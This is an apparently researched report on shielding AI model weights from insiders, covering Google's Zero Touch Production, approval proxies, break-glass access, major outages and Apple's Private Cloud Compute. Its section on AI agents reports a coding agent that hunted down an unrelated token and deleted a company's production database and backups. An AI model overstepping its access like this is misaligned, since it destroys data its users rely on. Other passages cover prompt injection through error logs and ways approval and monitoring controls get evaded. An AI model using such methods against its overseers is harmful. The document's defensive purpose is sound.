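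A thief has to move the data somewhere else, which gives the organization more chances to intervene. Snowden took documents over about nine months. Sharp had to download gigabytes over the internet, and his home IP address was exposed during the downloads. The time a theft takes depends on the route, however. Muneeb allegedly copied 1,805 files to a USB drive in six minutes, because they were already on his laptop.

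A limit on outgoing data would have slowed Sharp, but it wouldn't have affected Snowden's thumb drives or the files on Muneeb's laptop. To protect model weights, a company needs to block removable drives on its servers, restrict those servers' network connections and keep checkpoints off laptops. If it leaves one route open, a malicious administrator is in a good position to know about it, and an insider recruited by a foreign state may have expert help finding others.

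Requiring a second approver works against both sabotage and theft, but using it against theft disrupts routine work more. Administrators rarely need to delete a production database or a protected checkpoint, so they can usually wait for a colleague to agree. They read data much more often, and requiring approval each time would delay repairs and teach approvers to accept requests without checking them. Companies can more easily require approval for copying a whole checkpoint, but they also have to make sure that nobody can get the same data through many small reads.

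## Google's removal of direct access to production

Google avoids many approvals by automating most administrative work, so engineers seldom have to touch production, the machines that run its live services. It calls this approach Zero Touch Production. Each change to production is made by automation, checked first by software, or made by an engineer through an emergency route that leaves an audit record.

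### Typing errors and malicious engineers

In *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk at SREcon in Dublin, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) gave mistakes and malicious insiders as the two reasons for the change. In one of their examples, an engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts it down in a cluster that has them. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data, and a wildcard error makes it delete data on every machine. A malicious engineer, or an outsider with an engineer's credentials, could do the same things on purpose.

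The speakers assumed that each service needs 14 engineers to share its on-call work, so 100 services need 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1.4% for a single team (1 − 0.999¹⁴) and about 75% for all 1,400 engineers. By the same arithmetic, if an AI company has 50 administrators and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them is.

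Google also studied a sample of its outage reports. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were much larger than the cost of adopting it. This helps explain how Google could justify such a large project. An AI company that mainly fears theft can't use the same justification, because copying the weights doesn't cause an outage.

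The 2019 slides suggest ways to measure adoption, such as counting the people with production access, but give no adoption percentage. Beekley and Bird (2022) reported in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that nobody on their team, which runs security services, had permanent access that they could use alone, and that the team's manual changes had fallen by half in a year. By June 2024, according to Google's paper *How Google protects its production services*, the company applied its strictest controls to its most security-critical services and to products such as Cloud SQL, and was still working to make the controls easier for other teams to adopt.

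Outside accounts are more cautious. In This Time Self-Hosted's *Production Untouched by Human Hands*, an engineer who worked on such projects at a former employer calls the goal "mostly an aspiration" because some problems will still need human intervention.

### Approvals, safe proxies and temporary membership

Google's No Persons (NoPe) controls restrict administrators' access to production roles, the identities under which jobs run on Borg, Google's cluster manager. A member of a role can read, change or delete the role's data and run code with its permissions. If an AI company ran its model under such a role, every permanent member could copy the weights.

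The first control is multi-party approval. An engineer must give a business reason for access, and another authorised person has to agree. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends reasons that software can check, such as a ticket number. On an AI cluster, the system could confirm that the ticket is open and concerns the node the engineer wants to reach. A malicious administrator could still open a false ticket, so it would be safer to accept only tickets that the monitoring system created.

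Google also makes engineers work through safe proxies, services that run a defined set of commands for them without giving them a shell. Google's case study of safe proxies describes one called the Tool Proxy:

1. The engineer types the usual command with the Tool Proxy's name in front of it, which sends the command to the proxy.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may run the command.
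3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output.

The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers must otherwise use the proxy. The proxy can limit how fast changes take effect, so that a mistaken restart command doesn't reach every machine at once. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a job uses, can run without approval.

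The protection a proxy gives depends on its policy. The sample policy in Google's case study lets administrators run any Borg command once a lead has approved it, so the decision rests almost entirely with the lead. A stricter policy would list the permitted commands and the argument values engineers may use with them.

Access on demand covers work that the proxies can't handle. Engineers who are eligible for a role can request temporary membership in it, which requires a reason and another person's approval and typically lasts less than a day. Google monitors what people do with these grants and, for its most sensitive roles, reviews every grant afterwards. Reviewers also look for ways to make the next grant unnecessary, for example by adding the missing command to a proxy.

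### Draining a faulty machine

If a GPU node starts reporting memory errors, somebody has to drain it, which means moving its jobs elsewhere and keeping new ones off it until technicians repair it. Beekley and Bird rank four ways to change production by preference, and their team has to use the highest-ranked one that works. The table adds access on demand.

| Route | What the engineer does | What the engineer can do alone |
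|---|---|---|
| Automation | Nothing, because software detects the errors and drains the node | Nothing, unless they can change the automation |
| Guided tool | Selects the node in a tool that checks for spare capacity | Drain nodes, within the tool's limits |
| Approved command | Sends a colleague the exact command and a reason | Nothing until the colleague approves, then run that command once |
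| Access on demand | Requests temporary membership of the role that manages the nodes | Nothing until someone approves, then anything the role allows |
| Emergency access | Bypasses the normal tools, which alerts the security team | Potentially anything the account can reach |

A colleague who approves a drain command can see that it won't expose the weights, but one who approves a grant has to trust the engineer for the next few hours. If the node is running the model, that may mean trusting them with the weights.

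A command that is harmless when run once can do damage if an engineer repeats it often enough. For example, a malicious engineer could stop the whole training job by draining every node. The guided tool therefore needs to limit how many nodes can be out of service at once, regardless of who makes the request.

The emergency route is for incidents when both the tools and the approval system have failed. For Google's most security-critical services, even emergency access normally needs a second person's approval.

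### How Google reduced SSH in stages

Google once used SSH to administer its machines. Borg made direct logins unnecessary for most staff, but engineers still wanted SSH for debugging, learning how the systems worked and recovering from disasters, so Google removed SSH access gradually.

Google started by monitoring SSH centrally and controlling who could use it, with a system called HIBA (Host Identity Based Authorization). Google's *Announcing HIBA* (2021) introduced an open-source version that works with ordinary SSH certificates. According to Google's *HIBA* documentation, the certificate authority puts a description of each server, such as its owner and location, in the server's certificate, and a matching "grant" in the engineer's certificate. At login, the server compares the two and lets the engineer in only if everything in the grant matches.

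For example, a grant could name the GPU cluster and a location in Ohio. The engineer could then log in to the cluster's servers in Ohio but not those in Texas. If the grant left out the location, it would work in both places, so a CA that issues incomplete grants will give people more access than intended. Facebook's system needs a list of principals on every server, whereas HIBA keeps the rules in the certificates. Both work without contacting another service.

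Google logs SSH attempts on the target machine and at a central proxy, and software searches the commands for malicious behaviour. But Google acknowledges that detection is "inherently reactive" and that people can evade it. Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can trivially bypass many tools for recording interactive sessions.

Google then took shells away from most staff and replaced them according to what each team needed:

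- Teams that had used SSH for a few predictable commands got narrow APIs, which are small services that each do one job. A narrow API for a GPU cluster might return a node's error count and nothing else.
- Teams that couldn't predict their commands got a command proxy run by a security team. A program on each machine accepts commands only from this proxy, which considers the command, its arguments, the reason and how often the engineer has run it. Unusual commands need another person's approval.
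- A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure kept shells, but need another person's approval to open one. Google logs the complete session.

Google still lets one person open a shell alone if it is locked out of its own systems, using keys it keeps offline.

A command proxy lets the approver judge a specific command. An approved shell is a weaker control because the approver agrees before the engineer has typed anything and learns which commands were run only from the log. An AI company would probably need a few approved shells for its hardest GPU faults, but it could drain each node and remove the decrypted weights before anyone opened a shell there.

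### Why an engineer who can deploy code needs no shell

None of this would stop an engineer who could deploy unreviewed code, because a job running under a role with access to the weights could copy the checkpoints without anyone logging in to a node.

Google uses Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) to check every job before it starts. As Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes, an engineer other than the author first reviews the code. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a record of the source code it used. When someone submits the job, BAB checks whether the program and its settings meet the policy for the job's role. If they do, Borg gives the job the credentials it needs to reach other services. If they don't, Borg doesn't start the job, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy jobs.

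By default, Google requires review for a program's settings as well as its code. Otherwise, an engineer could steal data by changing the address to which a reviewed backup tool sends copies. The policy itself is code, so an engineer can't quietly relax it.

In an emergency, an engineer can set a flag that makes BAB allow unreviewed code to run. BAB then notifies the security team and the role's owners, and keeps a copy of the code. This is reasonable for an outage, but a malicious engineer at an AI company could finish copying the model weights before anyone read the notification. The company could close this gap by requiring a second person to approve the flag for roles that can read weights.

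Google also exempts some work that doesn't suit review before every run, including iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. More generally, it uses separate development machines for jobs that are neither reviewed nor isolated. This separation works less well at an AI company, where researchers may change their code many times a day and need the weights to test it.

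BAB doesn't protect against misuse of approved programs either. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an engineer could still shut down a job or roll it back to a version with a known security flaw. Google therefore also needs the proxies and approvals.

### From 438,000 account-hours to 6,000

The benefit of access on demand is easiest to see in account-hours, the total time that accounts hold a privilege. If an AI company has 50 administrators with standing root access, together they hold 438,000 account-hours of root a year (50 × 8,760 hours), and for most of that time they are asleep or doing something else.

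If each administrator instead gets ten one-hour grants a month, the total falls to 50 × 10 × 12, or 6,000 account-hours, a cut of 98.6%. At a random moment, a given administrator has about a 1.4% chance of holding root. With eight-hour grants, the total would be 48,000 account-hours, a cut of only 89%.

The cut makes a stolen password much less likely to work for a thief who buys it and tries it once. But malware on an administrator's laptop can wait for the next grant. At ten grants a month, the average gap between them is about 73 hours. If grants come at random times, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will start within a week.

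The administrator's request would be honest, so a careful approver would have no reason to refuse it. Once the grant began, the malware could inject its own commands into the session. An hour is long enough to copy several terabytes over a fast link. Access on demand therefore reduces this attacker's opportunities by much less than 98.6%.

Safe proxies help more here, because the malware can run only the commands that the proxy allows. If sensitive commands need individual approval, the malware has to request it, and a colleague may notice that the request is unrelated to the repair.

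Malware on an engineer's laptop may also have infected the laptop of the colleague who approves their requests. Barrett and colleagues consider this a key weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, where everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed workstation. Google found that giving people a second, more secure workstation was expensive and hard to maintain. The chapter instead recommends that engineers confirm their own very risky requests on a secured phone. The phone shows what the laptop actually requested, so malware on the laptop can't approve its own request. This doesn't stop malicious administrators, who would confirm their own requests, so a second person's approval remains the main defence against them.

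### Slower repairs and approval by habit

A common objection is that approvals slow down repairs. Beekley said that getting a command approved "takes a minute". When Meta trained on 100,000 GPUs, hardware failed about every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If the whole job had to wait a minute for someone to approve each repair, the cluster would lose 80 minutes a day, or nearly 6% of its time. Operators of a large AI cluster therefore have to automate common repairs before they can require approval for the rest.

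Beekley and Bird's team built a pipeline that automatically connects new machines to the network, but the machines now wait several days longer before they can run jobs. The team considered the delay worthwhile, although several idle days would be much more expensive on a GPU cluster. The team also decided that automating the replacement of a few unusual credentials would save only a couple of hours a year, so it kept the manual commands and required approval to run them.

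Approvers may also get into the habit of saying yes. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic also tested how well people spot dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software site that summarised the results, participants stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify making automated review the default in its product, so it had a stake in the outcome.

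An engineer who gets an occasional request from a colleague is in a different position from someone watching their own coding agent. In the account-hours example, 50 administrators sharing the approvals equally would each get 120 requests a year, or about one every three days. With so few, they are more likely to read each one. A company that sends its administrators dozens of requests a day would probably get results closer to those in Anthropic's test.

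Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, and infers that people read plans more carefully than individual commands. An AI company could therefore have a colleague approve a plan for the whole repair, and have the proxy refuse any command that isn't in the plan.

Code review has the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI now generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, warns that reading every line of this much code leads to "reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping". It recommends that engineers review designs and policies instead, and that the AI agent that writes code be kept separate from the one that tests or reviews it. BAB can check that a change went through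 the review process, but not that the reviewer understood it. If people read less of the code, a malicious engineer will find it easier to hide something in it.

Some approvers know that a request is suspicious but don't dare to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of a request from a manager and one from someone standing over the approver's desk. They suggest letting approvers report a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check a share of all approvals.

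Other approvers can't tell what a command does. A long script may look like a normal repair to anyone who didn't write it. Narrow APIs help because a request like "drain node 14" is easy to understand. For more complex commands, a dry run, which predicts a command's effects without carrying it out, would help. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require dry runs for any tool that AI agents use, and human approvers could benefit from them too.

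### Weaknesses in the proxies

A safe proxy can reach many machines, so it is an obvious target. Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* lists problems that the security company has found in such systems. Several of them let an attacker defeat the approval step:

- Many proxies have a web page for approving commands. A flaw in it may let a malicious website send an approval from the browser of someone who is logged in.
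- Approval requests often arrive through Slack or a similar service. An attacker may be able to fake these messages or block them.
- If engineers can edit the list of approvers, an attacker with an engineer's account can add an accomplice.
- A permitted command may accept dangerous arguments. A tool for copying log files could copy a checkpoint if the proxy didn't check the file's location.

Doyensec also notes that demand for these systems usually comes mainly from operations teams, who care more about preventing outages than keeping data secret. An AI company that copied such a design could end up with a proxy that prevents accidental shutdowns well but does little to protect its model weights.

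Google's case study addresses the risk of someone taking over the machine that runs the proxy. Each command runs with the engineer's permissions, and the proxy has none of its own. This limits the damage only if the target machine can verify who made the request. If it just accepts the name that the proxy passes on, an intruder on the proxy can claim to be any engineer. The engineer's own device could sign each request to prevent this.

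The proxy can also stop working. In the 2019 design, if the approval service was down, an engineer could ask to act alone and give a reason. An attacker who could crash the service might avoid the approval requirement this way, so its failure should alert the security team immediately.

### What a smaller company can copy

Google built most of this on its own cluster manager, build system and network, which few companies could reproduce. *The Path to Zero Touch Production* (McCarthy, 2024), a talk about companies that use Amazon's cloud, describes removing direct access as a good long-term goal but "rarely your highest ROI for security". McCarthy expects companies outside sensitive sectors to give everyone administrator access until they have 10 to 20 engineers, and to introduce just-in-time grants by the time they have about 500.

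That schedule would be too slow for an AI company whose weights a foreign state might want, and even a company with 50 engineers can hold weights as valuable as those of a much larger one. Such a company could still follow McCarthy's order of work. It would first measure who has access and make shells safer. It would then build alternatives to the shell, reduce standing access and make the alternatives pleasant to use, before making the remaining risky access harder to get. McCarthy estimates that 95% of the time engineers don't need an interactive session, so a few well-chosen tools could replace most logins.

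The company should track account-hours, the average time to approval and repair time. If repairs slow down a lot, engineers will look for ways around the controls. A rise in emergency access would be an early sign of this.

Just-in-time grants are probably the easiest part to copy. ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) lists more than 20 companies that have built or bought such a system, including Spotify, Discord and OpenAI. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool for Google Cloud. An engineer picks a role, and the tool finds colleagues who are eligible for the same role. The engineer chooses one of these colleagues, and the tool creates a signed request that names both people, the role and the reason. The request expires after a few hours.

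Letting the engineer choose the approver is convenient, but a malicious engineer could choose an accomplice. A company that adopts a tool like this should have the system pick the approver, at least for roles that can reach the weights.

A small team can also build simple narrow APIs from standard SSH. OpenSSH can restrict a key to running one command. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a key that only updates a web server's settings. The same method could let an engineer restart a GPU node without getting a shell on it. The method becomes hard to manage with many commands, and the company still needs to protect the script that runs.

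Google recommends introducing deployment checks one piece at a time, with formal code review before automatic enforcement. An AI company could begin with the few roles that can read complete checkpoints and leave its website and office software until later.

### AI agents that do administrators' work

AI agents now do some of the work that used to require an administrator, and standing access is just as dangerous when they have it. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion destroyed the company's production database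 and its backups.

Nobody had attacked PocketOS. The agent could do the damage because the token worked at any time for anyone who found it, and reaching the data with it required no second check.

Google applies much the same limits to agents as to engineers. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, a May 2026 blog post accompanying the white paper, that an agent has to meet the same security requirements as a human. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, each agent must have its own identity, separate from any person's, and get access only when it needs it. To drain a group of machines, an agent has to send a request to a separate control system instead of running a script. That system checks for spare capacity and enforces the same limits on people and agents.

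Google has an agent called AI Operator that responds to alerts, and has run it on thousands of incidents. An engineer has to approve what it proposes for critical operations, but it can act on minor incidents without approval. The control system first does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting changes. If the risk seems unusually high, it sends the request to an engineer instead. Engineers can pause every agent's actions at once with what Google calls a "Red Button".

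*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated incident. The agent chose a restart from a fixed list of tools, and the engineer confirmed it. When the restart failed, the agent investigated further, found a faulty settings change and wrote a correction for people to review. The policy could have required a second person's approval for a riskier command.

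These accounts come from the company that built the system and are mainly about preventing outages. The limits should still help against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in data that the agent reads. An agent that drains GPU nodes needs their error reports and the drain command, but it doesn't need to read model checkpoints. If it lacks permission to read them, instructions planted in an error log could make it take healthy nodes out of service, up to the rate limit, but couldn't make it copy the weights.

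## Emergency access when normal controls fail: Google and Facebook

Google's proxies, approval tools and login service can all fail, and a failure in one of them may lock out the engineers who could repair it. Companies therefore keep an emergency route around the normal controls, called break-glass access after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Engineers should use it rarely, and someone should review every use. Barrett and colleagues describe it as bypassing the authorisation system completely, which also makes it attractive to attackers.

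### Tools that depend on what they repair

Lockouts often come from a circular dependency, in which the tool engineers need to repair a system depends on that same system. IT World Canada describes a failure of Google's login service on 14 December 2020. A quota system wrongly recorded the service's usage as zero and cut its database storage, so the service couldn't save new data. Because the service rejects logins when its data is out of date, users got errors within minutes. Some of the tools Google's technicians needed for troubleshooting also failed.

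According to InfoQ (2026), circular dependencies in access to internal tools had also slowed Cloudflare's response to past outages. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare made removing these dependencies and changing its break-glass procedures part of a project that took priority over all other work. It finished the project in 2026.

### Google's smart cards and the locked safe

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with a lockout at Google on 27 September 2012. The company's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on its commuter buses had changed. Employees looked up the new one in an internal password manager, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The main copy of the service stopped responding under the load, and the backup took over the traffic and failed in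 the same way.

The on-call engineer had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without an outage. Restarting it required a smart card for a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that guards cryptographic keys. Google kept the cards in safes at several offices. Engineers in Australia couldn't open their safe because its combination was in the password manager.

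A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the restart still failed. The Australian team then took an hour to open its own safe with a power drill, and got the same error with those cards. After another hour, the engineers realised that a green light on the card reader didn't mean the card was in correctly, and that they had to turn it over.

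Google had sensibly put cards in more than one place, but that didn't help the Australian office, which had no independent copy of the safe combination. A paper copy in a sealed envelope, held by someone who couldn't reach the safe alone, would have solved this. It was lucky that someone had memorised a combination, but memorised combinations are a poor control against a malicious administrator, who could use one at any time. A yearly practice restart would probably have exposed both the missing combination and the confusing card reader.

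### How Facebook disconnected its data centres

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 was much larger. Facebook (2021) gave this sequence the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check spare capacity took down every connection in the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it.
2. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. They treated this as a sign of a bad connection and stopped advertising their own addresses, so the rest of the internet couldn't find Facebook.
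3. Engineers couldn't get in over the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate one for managing equipment. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.
4. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. Even someone standing beside the routers and servers would find them hard to modify.
5. The engineers restored the backbone and then brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused more failures.

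Facebook's post gives no clock times. The outage began at about 11:39 am Eastern Time, according to Communications of the ACM, which cites the network-monitoring company Kentik. It lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a speaker from Meta. During the outage, a Facebook employee told NBC News that there was "no internal tooling" and that everyone was "just sort of standing around", according to APNIC (2021), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

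Facebook's SSH certificates didn't help because engineers had no network path to the servers. The out-of-band network, which was supposed to provide one, had also failed. Facebook didn't explain why, so it's unclear whether it shared a component with the main network or had a separate fault.

News reports cited by Communications of the ACM said engineers could not enter the data centres at all, whereas Facebook said that entry took extra time. Facebook didn't say how much of the six-hour outage this delay accounted for. It still considered slower recovery from a rare event worth accepting in return for much better security every day. An AI company guarding model weights has even more reason to accept this tradeoff.

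Facebook regularly ran "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline. The drills helped engineers restart everything safely, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

### OpenAI knew the cause but couldn't apply the fix

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers were locked out of AI clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that a new monitoring service made every node in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, which administrators use to control a cluster. The requests overwhelmed the servers in most of OpenAI's large clusters. Programs on the nodes then lost the DNS service they used to find one another.

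OpenAI's engineers received alerts at 3:13 pm Pacific Time and identified the cause at 3:16. They only had to remove the new service, but doing so required the API servers, which were overloaded. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 pm. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares this with Facebook's outage, since in both cases the failure that broke the product also broke the engineers' tools.

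The API servers were too busy to handle the engineers' requests, so a spare password in a safe wouldn't have helped. The engineers regained control by shrinking clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface and adding capacity to the API servers. OpenAI had no emergency route for this situation and promised to build one that would work "in any circumstances". For an overload, this could mean reserving some API capacity for administrators or giving them another way to stop the flood of requests.

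Such a route could also expose the weights, since full control of Kubernetes amounts to root on the nodes. Removing a faulty monitoring service doesn't require that much power. A narrower emergency route could let engineers remove recent deployments or block network traffic, but not start anything new.

### Credentials that outlast the outage

Google advises in its recovery guidance that emergency credentials shouldn't depend on single sign-on unless the company can replace it with a version that has few dependencies. It also warns that short-lived credentials become a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them.

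Suppose a company issues an emergency credential every seven days, each valid for seven days. If a three-day outage starts at a random time, there is a 43% chance (3/7) that the credential will expire before the outage ends. Issuing a new seven-day credential every day solves this, because the latest one always has at least six days left, but a thief who copies it has just as long to use it.

Google requires approval to open a shell. The only exception is for offline SSH keys, which let one person open a shell alone during a lockout. Google keeps these keys on tamper-resistant hardware, creates them through a separate process that auditors can check, and records a complete transcript of every session that uses them.

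Offline storage protects well against a compromised administrator, because malware on a laptop can't copy a key that isn't connected to anything. It protects less against a malicious administrator, because anyone who can retrieve the hardware alone can also open a shell alone, and the transcript may help catch them only afterwards. Google doesn't explain how many people can take the hardware out of storage.

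Keeping that transcript away from root is also harder in an emergency, because the central log store may be unreachable. A company could instead record the session on the computer the administrator connects from, as long as the administrator doesn't control it. A suitable place for that computer is a "panic room", a location with extra physical security. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting some emergency access to such rooms and to a small group of engineers.

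Taking a key out of storage should set off an alarm that doesn't depend on the company's main network, such as a message over a mobile network. After the emergency, the company should replace the key, because the computer that used it may have kept a copy. It can prepare spares, as Netflix recommends for CA keys. It must also be able to revoke the emergency key. Google warns against exempting accounts from revocation, including those of senior employees, because such accounts are particularly valuable to attackers.

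Drills should give staff practice with emergency access as well as test the keys. Google recommends setting a maximum time between practice sessions and making emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones, since people under stress fall back on habit. It added an emergency mode to the Chrome extensions its staff already used for remote access. It also recommends an emergency chat or phone system with as few dependencies as possible.

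In one annual exercise, Google tested whether engineers could use their break-glass credentials to reach the corporate and production networks while the normal access-control services were down. The security team confirmed that the right alert appeared and that the request was legitimate. Checking legitimacy matters because a malicious administrator could use a drill as cover if everyone expected alarms and ignored them.

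### Splitting a key among five custodians

A company can prevent one person from retrieving an emergency key alone by dividing it among several custodians. With a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three of five custodians can recover the key, while any two learn nothing about it. If the key were simply cut into five pieces, each piece would reveal part of it, and losing one would make the key useless.

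For a small example, suppose the secret is 42 and all the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12. The company picks two random numbers, 7 and 11, and uses them to build a formula:

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 11x²

Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. After wrapping around, their shares are 60, 3, 65, 52 and 61. The company then destroys the formula. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out the secret, f(0). For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 60 − 3 × 3 + 65 = 236, which wraps around to 42.

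Custodians 1 and 2 alone would have to guess the third share. Each of its 97 possible values gives a different secret, so they know no more than before. Real systems use much larger numbers, which rule out guessing.

Once three custodians combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can use the whole key alone. A hardware security module (HSM) can avoid this by keeping the key inside the device. Thales' *HSM Administration Guide* describes splitting secrets so that a set number of holders must take part. The custodians still have to stay and watch how the administrator uses the key. Otherwise, their approval covers anything the administrator does with it.

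Split custody serves much the same purpose as multi-party approval, but the custodians can refuse access without approval software. It therefore suits lockouts, when that software may have failed.

### How many custodians to require

Requiring more custodians makes abuse harder but raises the risk that the company can't assemble enough of them. Suppose each of five custodians is reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least k of them is the sum of C(5, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2⁵⁻ⁱ for every i from k to 5, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. The last column assumes that each custodian also has a 1% chance of being willing to abuse the key, again independently.

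| Custodians needed | Chance of reaching enough | Chance of lockout | Chance that enough would abuse the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Two | 99.33% | 0.67% | 0.098% |
| Three | 94.21% | 5.79% | 0.001% |

Requiring two custodians instead of one is an easy choice, because it cuts the risk of abuse by a factor of 50 and adds less than one percentage point to the risk of lockout. A third is harder to justify. If the company expects one emergency during the period that the abuse figures cover, a third custodian is worthwhile only if abuse would do at least 53 times as much harm as a lockout. That might well be true for a key that opens the weight store, but it almost certainly isn't for one that only restarts a monitoring service.

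Adding more custodians can be better than lowering the number required. If any three of eight can recover the key, the chance of lockout falls to 0.12% and the chance of abuse is about 0.005%. Both are lower than with two of five, but the company has three more people to train and three more shares to protect.

Real emergencies also make custodians harder to reach, especially if the outage takes down the company's chat system. If each of five custodians has a 50% chance of being reachable, the chance of lockout rises to 19% when the company needs two of them and to 50% when it needs three. The custodians should therefore live in different places and have a way to contact one another that doesn't use the company's systems.

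### When a stalled training run is an emergency

An outage on an AI cluster may stop a training run while a public service keeps working. The stalled run wastes money, but it can usually restart from its last checkpoint. If a run uses 100,000 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each, an idle hour costs $200,000. If theft of the weights would cost $1 billion, using break-glass access to save that hour is worthwhile only when it adds less than a 0.02% chance of theft. Under these assumptions, the company would usually do better to wait an hour for a second approver than to let one person reach the weights alone.

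Ordinary hardware faults can't count as emergencies either, because on a cluster as large as Meta's, engineers would use break-glass access dozens of times a day and nobody would notice one more use. Barrett and colleagues warn that frequent use makes break-glass access feel routine. They suggest that a team review the past week's emergency access at its regular meeting, where colleagues can spot someone who keeps opening a resource they don't need. Google also looks for outside attackers centrally, because each team may see only one or two odd events from an intruder who is moving between teams.

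A public outage is a better reason to use emergency access, particularly if other organisations depend on the model for urgent work. But it justifies only the access needed for the repair. To fix an outage in 2024, OpenAI's engineers had to remove a monitoring service, which doesn't require reading a model checkpoint.

If weights are leaving the network, one engineer should be able to cut the connection alone, because a thief could finish taking them while the company waits for three custodians. A malicious engineer could use this power only to interrupt the service, which the company can reverse. Reconnecting the network should require a second person, because an intruder who still had access could otherwise resume the theft.

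## Servers with no administrator shell: Apple Private Cloud Compute and AWS Nitro

On some servers, companies have removed even the emergency shell. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for the company's phones and computers. Apple engineers can't open a command line on a PCC server, even during an outage. AWS has removed its own staff's logins from Nitro, the hardware and software underneath the servers it rents out.

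*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, explains why it has no administrator shell. A company can control who opens a break-glass shell, but it is very hard to limit what that person does once inside. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage might copy users' data by accident. Ransomware gangs also target administrators' credentials to use these shells.

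Apple's guarantees cover users' data rather than model weights. But denying everyone a shell on a server also removes the most direct way to reach the weights in its memory.

### What Apple left out

Each PCC server runs a cut-down version of the software behind iOS and macOS on Apple's own chips. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose monitoring software to meet a requirement it calls "no privileged runtime access". Under this requirement, no interface may let Apple's reliability engineers bypass the privacy guarantees, and nobody may add such an interface while the server is running.

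PCC must prevent administrators from adding software, because an administrator who can install software can install a shell. A PCC node runs only the code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. The node also can't compile new code.

Ordinary server logs can contain anything a programmer chose to print, including a user's request. PCC nodes have no general logging and send out only logs and metrics that engineers have specified in advance and reviewers have audited. A program on the node filters the outgoing logs. Apple released that program's source code in October 2024, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains.

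Even a narrow channel can carry a lot of data if many nodes use it. Suppose each node is allowed to send one kilobyte of metrics a second. A malicious program that hid model weights in the metrics would need about 32 years to send a terabyte from one node, but under 12 days from 1,000 nodes. An AI company that copies this design should therefore cap the total rate for the whole fleet as well as the rate for each node.

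### How a phone checks a server

Before a phone sends anything, it confirms that the node runs software Apple has listed publicly:

1. When the node starts, Secure Boot allows only code that Apple has signed. The hardware also records measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the code. Changing the code changes its measurement.
2. Apple enters the measurements of every release in a public transparency log. It can add entries, but it can't remove one without detection.
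3. The phone asks for available nodes and receives a small set. Each node supplies a certificate and an attestation, a signed statement of its measurements.
4. The phone checks the certificate and compares the measurements with the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed both checks can read it.
6. One of these nodes decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

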